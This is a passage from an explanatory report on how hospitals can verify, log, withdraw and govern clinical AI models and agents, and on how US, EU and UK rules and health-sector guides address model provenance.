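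The prototype used a single ledger on one machine, with no other parties and no process for reaching agreement, so it tested something close to a hash chain. In nine simulated scenarios with about 43,000 model runs, the system consistently detected integrity violations. The preprint gives the added delay as under 11 milliseconds in one place and under 5 in another, both short. It also reports a score of 0.93 on a quality index it introduces, which is weak evidence that the system is ready for a hospital.

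The main difference between these kinds of log is who would have to cooperate to change an old entry unnoticed.

| Type of log | Who could change an old entry unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary database | One administrator with enough access |
| Hash chain, with the latest value held outside | The administrator and the outsider together |
| Blockchain run by one hospital | The hospital's own administrators |
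| Blockchain shared by several institutions | Enough members acting together; the number depends on the rules |

Inside one hospital, a blockchain adds almost nothing to a hash chain with an outside witness, because the same IT department controls every copy. A blockchain might be useful to the five hospitals that train a model together, if none of them wants another to run the shared log. They could instead exchange their latest hash values every hour, which would be much simpler.

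All four logs will accept a false entry from the program that writes them. If the server runs B2 but reports A7, every copy of the log will contain the same mistake. The component that loads the model should therefore calculate the model's hash rather than copy a name from a settings file.

### How the hospital learns about a bad part

In the methotrexate example, a phone call revealed the fault. More often, a supplier or security researcher will warn the hospital, which will then have to work out whether the warning applies to its systems. Suppliers can publish warnings in a machine-readable format, along with statements of which products a known flaw does or does not affect. Software can then compare the warning with the hospital's AIBOM.

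A match is often harmless. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI*, cite an estimate that attackers can't exploit about 95% of the vulnerabilities in listed software components once those components are part of a finished product. For example, the assistant might include a package with a flaw in its PDF reader but never open a PDF.

Radanliev and colleagues combined component lists with evidence of what had run, which reduced false alarms by up to 42% compared with simple matching. Adding AI-specific parts to the lists changed the verdict in 31% of the cases that involved them. The tests used synthetic systems with 50 to 5,000 components, so these figures may not hold in a hospital.

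A model fault like B2's calls for more caution than a fault in an unused PDF reader, because the model has already written lists for patients and later findings about how it runs can't undo that.

### Taking the model out of use

The hospital can withdraw B2 in this order:

1. Remove B2 from the list of approved models, so that no server can load it again.
2. Stop the server that is running it. A model already in memory keeps working after its approval ends.
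3. Look for other copies, such as backups, test systems and models fine-tuned from B2.
4. Lock the file away but keep it for the investigation.
5. Search for affected drafts and contact the patients.

The signature on B2 will remain valid throughout, so every server must consult a current copy of the approved list.

If the hospital goes back to A7, the old parts may not work with the new ones, as Cesarano and Monperrus explain. A search index works only with the program that converted its passages into vectors. If index 32 uses a newer conversion program and the hospital restores last week's whole agent, the agent will convert its questions the old way, retrieve poor passages from the new index, and give no error.

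Cesarano and Monperrus want AI systems to have a lockfile, a file that fixes a complete set of versions known to work together. The assistant's lockfile would name A7, instructions 12, index 31 and the matching conversion program. It should leave out the weekly drug data and any guideline that a medical society has since withdrawn.

If the hospital rents its model, a lockfile can record which version the hospital wants, but the provider can still stop offering that version. The contract would have to guarantee access to the earlier version for some period after an upgrade.

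### Stop, warn or go back

When a check fails during care, the hospital can stop the assistant, let it continue with a warning, or return to an earlier version. The right choice depends on what failed and whether clinicians can compensate for it.

| Failed check | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| The model's hash does not match | Stop that copy and load a verified spare |
| Someone has withdrawn the model as unsafe | Stop it; return to an earlier approved set if the fault does not affect that set |
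| The draft may belong to another patient | Withhold the draft and investigate |
| The drug data is a few days late | Continue, show the date, and have a pharmacist check for new warnings |
| The log is unavailable | Stop new drafts, because nobody could trace them later |

A warning is useful only if the reader can act on it. A pharmacist can look up this week's drug warnings, but a message that the model's signature is invalid doesn't help them find which line of the list might be wrong. After a few such messages, people will dismiss them.

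If the system can't produce a reliable score, Oke wants the screen to show that the assessment is unavailable and why. It should not show an old score or default to "low risk", and clinicians should continue with their usual assessment. The discharge assistant should likewise not offer yesterday's draft.

Stopping also has a safety cost. Suppose 3% of lists contain a serious error when the assistant drafts them and a pharmacist checks them, compared with 4% when staff write them by hand. A harmful change to the model would raise the rate to 23%. These rates are invented, but with 60 discharges a day they show how the choice works:

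- extra errors per day from stopping = 60 × (4% − 3%) = 0.6
- extra errors per day from running a harmful model = 60 × (23% − 3%) = 12
- stopping is safer if the chance of a harmful change is above 0.6 / 12 = 5%

Under these assumptions, an unexplained hash mismatch would probably justify stopping the assistant. Stopping is harder to justify if manual work is much worse, for instance because the hospital has cut pharmacy staff since it introduced the assistant. A verified spare copy avoids most of this dilemma, since the server can load it within minutes. The hospital should also practise working without the assistant, or staff will forget how.

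### Expired certificates

An expired certificate means something different for a signed file than for a connection. If a timestamp shows that the developer signed the model before the certificate expired, software that rejects the model because of the expiry has a faulty rule.

The certificate used for a connection identifies a running program. The discharge agent's certificate lasts an hour. If the agent renews it every 30 minutes and the identity service fails at 2 a.m., the agent's current certificate will expire in 30 to 60 minutes. By 3 a.m. every agent in the hospital will have lost access. Longer-lived certificates would give staff more time for repairs, but would also give a thief more time to use a stolen one. A good compromise is to keep certificates short-lived and sound an alarm at the first failed renewal.

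Staff may be tempted to switch off certificate checks to get the assistant working again. This would let an attacker pose as the record server and collect patient data. Overriding the check for one known connection is much safer.

### Emergency overrides

Suppose the drug company forgets to renew the certificate for its online interaction checker. The certificate expired at midnight, but the server still uses the same key. An IT manager confirms by phone that the company has not lost the key. The manager and the duty pharmacist could then allow the connection for four hours while the company gets a new certificate.

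Koch argues that an exception should cover a specific item for a limited time, and that the system should check the exception again just before acting. For the interaction checker, the exception would name one server and one key and end automatically after four hours.

Oke sets similar limits on emergency ("break-glass") access to patient data. A named person must give a reason, the access must be narrow and brief, and someone must review it afterwards. A doctor may need this access to see an unconscious patient's allergies during a login failure. Oke would not allow it just to keep an optional risk score running, and the same reasoning applies to the discharge assistant.

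No override should allow a draft for the wrong patient or restore a model that the hospital has withdrawn as dangerous. When the hospital grants an exception, the log should store the exception's number with every draft that depends on it. If the drug company later discovers that someone stole its key, staff can search for that number to find the patients whose drafts relied on the exception.

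## What do regulators and health-sector bodies ask for, and what do they leave out?

No US federal or EU law in force at the end of 2026 specifically requires a hospital to check a hash or signature on the AI model it runs. The binding rules apply mostly to medical device makers and focus on ordinary software, training data and access to patient records. The most detailed requests, including those about AI agents, come from voluntary guides that American health organisations wrote for each other.

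Which provenance rules apply therefore depends largely on whether a tool counts as a medical device. If the hypothetical hospital also used a program that looks for blood clots on CT scans, that program would be a device on both sides of the Atlantic, because it analyses images to help diagnose a disease. The discharge-medication assistant is harder to classify. US law excludes some decision-support software from the device rules if it doesn't analyse images or signals and a professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. An assistant that links every drug on its draft to a prescription lets the pharmacist do that review, so it could well be excluded, and its vendor would then not have to follow the device rules on provenance.

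### US device rules

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, covers devices whose software can connect to the internet and could be open to attack. A company that applies to the FDA to market such a device must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. It must also maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and supply a software bill of materials listing commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components.

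The manufacturer submits the list to the FDA. Section 524B doesn't require the manufacturer to give hospitals a copy, and it doesn't mention model weights or training data. The clot detector's list could name the library that runs the model but leave out the public model the manufacturer started from. If researchers later found that the public model was poisoned, the list wouldn't help anyone find the affected devices.

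FDA guidance fills part of this gap. It is not binding, but a manufacturer that ignores it has to satisfy the FDA's reviewers in some other way. The guidance on device cybersecurity recommends that manufacturers give users the software list in machine-readable form, and that devices verify software updates cryptographically and check the integrity of incoming data.

In January 2025, the FDA published a separate draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that covers the model and its data. It asks manufacturers to describe where the training and test data came from, how people labelled them and which patients they represent. It also names data poisoning as a threat manufacturers should consider.

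The FDA can approve some model changes in advance. A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how the company will make and test them, and what effect they could have. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can release a retrained clot detector without a new application, as long as the change stays within the plan. A hospital that has pinned the old model's hash will see a mismatch after such an update, even though the update is legal. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026) advises hospitals to ask the vendor, before using a device, whether such a plan exists and what it covers.

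### Access to patient data under HIPAA

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, applies whether or not a tool is a device. It covers hospitals and the companies that handle identifiable patient data for them. Four of its technical standards bear on identity and integrity:

- The hospital must allow access only to people or software programs that it has granted access rights.
- Each user must have a unique name or number.
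- The hospital must protect patient data from improper alteration or destruction.
- It must verify that a person or entity seeking access is the one claimed.

The first standard covers the discharge agent because it includes "software programs", although the rule is much older than AI agents. But the rule does not describe how an agent should prove its identity, or require the log to name the doctor the agent acted for. A hospital could give all its agents one service account and argue that it had granted access to that account.

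The integrity standard also does not strictly require an electronic mechanism to confirm that nobody has altered the data. The mechanism is "addressable", which means that the hospital must either use one or document why it would not be reasonable and, where appropriate, do something equivalent. The standard does not cover the model that reads the data.

In January 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed a stricter version. It would largely abolish the addressable category, require a written inventory of technology, and require unique identifiers for the hospital's technology assets, which could include an agent, as well as for users. The department has since taken the final rule off its current agenda and delayed it until at least July 2027, according to the EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026).

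The association, which represents makers of record systems, objects that the proposal relies on outside standards without naming them. For example, passwords would have to follow "current authoritative source recommendations". A hospital could follow one respected source and learn during an investigation that the regulator expected it to follow another.

In November 2026, HHS finalised a HIPAA rule that changes the Privacy Rule but not the Security Rule (National Law Review, *United States Department of Health and Human Services Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy Rule Overhaul*, 2026), although some descriptions call it a security update. Hospitals will have to send records to health apps that patients choose, and they may not use identity checks that impede a patient's access. Most of these duties apply from 19 July 2027. The law will therefore limit how burdensome a hospital's login checks for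 patients' apps can be, without changing the standards for how strong they must be.

### The federal model card and its removal

For almost two years, one federal rule required that hospitals receive information about AI models. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. In 2024, 99% of hospitals reported having it.

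From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to give users 31 of its "source attributes". The HIMSS *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists attributes including the developer, the funding source, the release and revision dates, the intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training and test data. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) points out that the duty applied only to tools supplied as part of certified software. If the hospital bought its discharge assistant from a separate vendor, the rule placed no duty on that vendor. None of the 31 attributes was a hash or a signature, so a hospital could not use them to verify that the description of a sepsis model matched the file on its server.

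In December 2025 ONC proposed removing the requirement, and it published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. From 28 December 2026, developers of certified software no longer have to provide source attributes or manage the risks of predictive tools. The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) notes that customer contracts, FDA requirements and nondiscrimination law may still impose similar duties.

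ONC's main reason was that few clinicians looked at the information. When it proposed the change, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The evidence on use came from developers, who had an interest in the outcome, and it covered the wrong readers. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that a large majority of public comments on the question opposed the removal, and that some identified the real readers as a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams. A safety committee would want the description of a model before approving it, even though a pharmacist may never open that description during a shift.

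The EHR Association was pleased with much of HTI-5 (EHR Association, 2026), though its first statement did not mention source attributes.

In the final HTI-5 rule, ONC removed 14 of its certification programme's 60 criteria, after proposing to remove 34. It kept the privacy and security criteria, which it had proposed to drop. One of them requires software to compute a hash when it exchanges health information and to check on receipt that the information has not changed. Federal certification has no comparable requirement for a model that reads the information.

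ONC also left unsettled how its rules treat outside AI agents. The rules against information blocking restrict hospitals and developers from obstructing access to records. ONC had proposed to clarify that automated processes, including autonomous AI systems, count as accessing and using health information under these rules. It did not adopt the clarification, though the existing rules still apply when automated technologies are involved, according to the Legal 500 article *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). ONC may return to the subject in a further proposal, HTI-6. In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), which explains HTI-5, ONC says it looks forward to products that combine FHIR with the Model Context Protocol, so it expects agents to reach records through the kind of tools described earlier.

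### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually belongs to class IIa or higher. The manufacturer then needs an assessment from a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated. If the software uses AI, this requirement makes it "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act. The clot detector would be high-risk, and the discharge assistant probably would be too if a company sold it in Europe.

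Three articles of the AI Act matter most here.

**Article 10**, on data governance, requires the developer to examine and manage its training, validation and test data, including their collection, origin, labelling and cleaning. These requirements cover much of the seven-item record for the five hospitals' discharge data, but they do not include a hash of the dataset.

**Article 12** requires the system to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. The article doesn't list the required fields for medical AI, so a log containing only the name "discharge-model" might comply and still be useless in a recall. The hospital and the developer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. If a patient discovers a medication error a year later, the logs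 could already have been deleted.

**Article 15** covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. High-risk systems must resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers need measures against poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components, which include the kind of edited open-weight model that Han and colleagues produced. Article 15 leaves the method to the developer, which could be signatures, testing or something else.

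The two laws are meant to work together, so a manufacturer can keep one technical file and go through one assessment for both. The device regulation also requires the manufacturer to assign a new device identifier when a change to the software alters its performance, safety, intended use or interpretation of data. New or modified algorithms are among the regulation's examples of such changes. A hospital could use the identifier to tell two approved versions apart, but not to detect whether someone had altered the installed copy.

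The AI Act's high-risk duties are now due to apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, instead of August 2027. An EU omnibus law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 set this date and moved the other high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a different list in the AI Act. If legislators agree, the three articles would no longer apply to devices directly, and the EU would have to introduce such duties through device law.

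The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act, but England has two clinical safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. They apply even if the software is not a medical device. DCB0160 requires a hospital to have a clinical safety officer, a hazard log and a written safety case. The discharge assistant's hazard log should therefore include the danger that the server loads a withdrawn model. The standards predate the current generation of AI and prescribe no specific controls for models, so how well the safety case covers this danger depends on whether somebody thinks of it.

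### The health sector's own guides

The Health Sector Coordinating Council is a coalition of private American health organisations that advises the government on threats to the sector. Its cybersecurity group has almost 500 members, including hospitals, insurers and device makers. In April and May 2026 the group published two long guides that go further than any of the laws above.

Neither guide is compulsory, and a hospital breaks no law by ignoring the May guide. That guide uses "must" for a baseline, "should" for a strongly recommended practice and "may" for an optional extra. Organisations that adopt it are asked to turn each "must" into an internal rule.

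The Health Sector Coordinating Council wants hospitals to keep an inventory of every AI system, listing its purpose, data, owner and sponsor. Each entry should also include the deployed model version, the age of its training data and the versions of the software it depends on. The Council's guide warns that a hospital can acquire AI without buying it, for example when an automatic update adds an AI feature to a record system. A hospital that updates its inventory only when it signs a contract would miss such features.

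The May guide recommends contracts that require vendors to provide model cards, notice of updates and incidents, and, where applicable, access to logs. Vendors should also supply new test results before the hospital accepts a material update. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) recommends only that hospitals "strive for" transparency about training data, depending on the use and its risk. According to the guide, some vendors impose one-sided contracts or refuse to sign the agreement that HIPAA requires for handling patient data.

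The passage on non-human identities (the accounts, keys, tokens and certificates that programs use) is close to the design described earlier for the discharge agent. Hospitals must:

- keep an inventory of these identities
- give each system the least access it needs, so that an agent that reads medication lists can't modify orders
- rotate credentials and revoke them when a system retires
- record both the AI system and the human who authorised its operation
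- never run an AI system under a shared human account
- prevent an AI system from widening its own permissions

The hospital can record the fourth item even for the lists that the assistant prepares at 5 a.m. with no doctor logged in, because the person who authorised the system's operation could be its registered owner. When the assistant drafts a list at Dr Lindqvist's request, the hospital should record her name as well, though the guide does not clearly require this.

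On models, the May guide calls for hashes of each version and digital signatures to verify integrity before deployment. As the Kubernetes example showed, this check does not cover a file that changes after deployment and before the server reloads it. The guide is more thorough about keeping evidence, and recommends that hospitals retain every deployed version with its weights, configuration and prompt templates. It also recommends keeping logs of AI outputs as part of the clinical record when those outputs informed a decision. Staff could then repeat the test that exposed model B2 in the methotrexate case several years later.

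How much of this a hospital does depends on its own risk rating. The April guide, which has four levels of impact, rates decision support as "medium" when clinicians make the final decision, and automated medication dosing recommendations as "high". The discharge assistant resembles both, so two hospitals could in good faith rate it differently and apply quite different checks. At the higher level, the May guide calls for independent security testing that includes AI-specific attacks.

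### Which parts does each instrument cover?

The table marks a part as covered if the text both names or plainly includes it and requires or recommends some control on its identity, integrity or origin. General duties to keep a system secure do not count. Agents are marked as covered if the text addresses their own identity or permissions.

| Instrument | Models | Training data | Live data | Agents | Tools |
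|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Required, as software inside a device |
| FDA guidance for devices | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Absent | Recommended |
| HIPAA Security Rule | Absent | Required, if patients are identifiable | Required | Required, for access to patient data | Required, for access to patient data |
| ONC certification before 28 December 2026 | Required | Required | Required | Absent | Absent |
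| ONC certification after HTI-5 | Absent | Absent | Required | Absent | Absent |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk devices from August 2028 | Required | Required | Absent | Absent | Required |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Required | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Health Sector Coordinating Council guides | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |

The AI Act covers tools through Article 25, but the requirement is limited. The developer of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the suppliers of its tools and components that gives the developer the information and technical access it needs. The Act doesn't require signed tool definitions, although such an agreement could.

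The live-data column has a similar weakness. HIPAA protects a record from improper changes, and ONC's rule protects it in transit, but neither covers a withdrawn guideline that is still in the search index. The AI Act requires a hospital that controls the input data to ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative, but this requirement doesn't cover where the data came from.

No row obliges anyone to link a particular output to the exact model that wrote it.

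### Hospital-built tools and general-purpose models

Hospitals face the fewest requirements when they assemble the assistant themselves. Section 524B applies to anyone who submits a marketing application to the FDA, so a hospital that builds a tool for its own patients and submits no application does not have to supply a software list under it. HIPAA still applies, because the tool reads patient records.

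An EU regulation explicitly lets a health institution make and use its own device without the usual assessment if, among other conditions, it does not transfer the device to another legal entity, it has a suitable quality system, and no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs. The device must still satisfy the regulation's general safety requirements. But because no notified body has to assess the device, it seems to fall outside the AI Act's definition of a high-risk device. If the five hospitals that want to train a model together are separate legal entities, they could not simply share the model under this exemption.

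The developer of the open-weight model is also outside the device rules, because it does not offer the model for a medical purpose. But EU law requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and normally to give documentation to companies that build on the model. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from the documentation duty unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. An eight-billion-parameter model is very unlikely to qualify, so the hospital might receive only the public summary. From that summary, the hospital could learn what kinds of text the developer used, but not whether Alber's false vaccine articles were among them.

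The sector's April guide doesn't fill this gap, because it excludes AI that hospitals develop internally and calls for a separate framework. The May guide helps somewhat by requiring organisations that develop or fine-tune models to control the data in their training pipelines, and by treating outside models, fine-tuning datasets and plugins as possible attack routes.

US nondiscrimination law also applies to tools that are not devices. Hospitals that receive federal funds must make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision-support tools use race, sex, age or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. Developers of record software previously had to disclose some of those inputs to hospitals through the source attributes. After HTI-5 they no longer have to, though hospitals must still make these efforts.

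### Should these controls be compulsory?

Supporters of mandates can point to Schorlemmer and colleagues' study of software registries, which found that developers signed nearly every file when signatures were required and hardly any when they were optional. Many of the required signatures were invalid, but roughly 71% of files on the registry that required them had a valid one, far more than where signing was optional.

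A mandate would also make recalls more reliable. If a model turns out to be poisoned, the hospitals that most need a warning are those that don't know they have the model. A hospital with a strong legal team can get component lists through its contracts, but a warning system works only if nearly every hospital has them.

Accountability is another argument. In October 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, released government records about a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The government had sent compliance demands to four of the six AI vendors without announcing it. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and 84% were approved after clinicians had reviewed them, according to Nonalgorithmic:

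- share of the AI's non-approvals that reviewers changed = (84 − 62) / (100 − 62) ≈ 58%

This figure isn't an error rate, because the AI may have been designed to pass doubtful cases to the reviewers. The public can discuss it only because somebody had to keep the records and a court case made them public.

Opponents argue that paperwork can be expensive without protecting anyone. HHS expects HTI-5 to save about $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule, including the removal of many criteria unrelated to AI, so it doesn't show what the source attributes cost. No study appears to have measured whether the attributes prevented any harm while they were in force.

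Whether removal saves money overall depends on who does the work afterwards. Suppose a vendor needs 200 hours to document a model properly and has 400 hospital customers. If each hospital instead spends 10 hours obtaining the same facts:

- total work for the hospitals = 400 × 10 = 4,000 hours

These numbers are invented, but commenters on HTI-5 also warned that deregulation would move the burden to hospitals. ONC replied that customers probably already pay for the removed functions and might now see the prices separately. The Legal 500 article *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that ONC also assumed developers would invest their savings rather than lower their prices. Hospitals should therefore expect more work without lower prices.

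Duties placed on hospitals would be hardest on small ones. A rural hospital with one IT manager could not carry out everything in the May guide, and a law requiring it to do so might just make it give up useful tools. The guide itself allows hospitals with fewer than 200 beds to use existing committees, and lets hospitals with few resources rely partly on the vendor's security tests. But small hospitals have the least power to demand information in a contract, so they would gain most from duties placed on suppliers.

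The trade-secret objection to disclosure is much stronger for some facts than for others. A list of training data can reveal a company's business partners or help a competitor copy its methods, but a version number, a file's hash and the signer's name reveal almost nothing about how the company built the model. A developer could file the full record of sensitive facts with a regulator, as manufacturers already do with software lists at the FDA, and give hospitals a signed statement that the record exists.

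A mandate therefore seems most justified for a short record that every supplier provides with each release, stating who made the release, its exact hash, which model it came from and what changed. A vendor that manages its releases properly already has these facts. Detailed descriptions of training data cost more to produce and are more sensitive, so regulators could reasonably require them only for tools that could seriously harm a patient. Under either mandate, the hospital would still have a duty to test the assistant, and a law that let a completed form replace that test could leave patients worse off.
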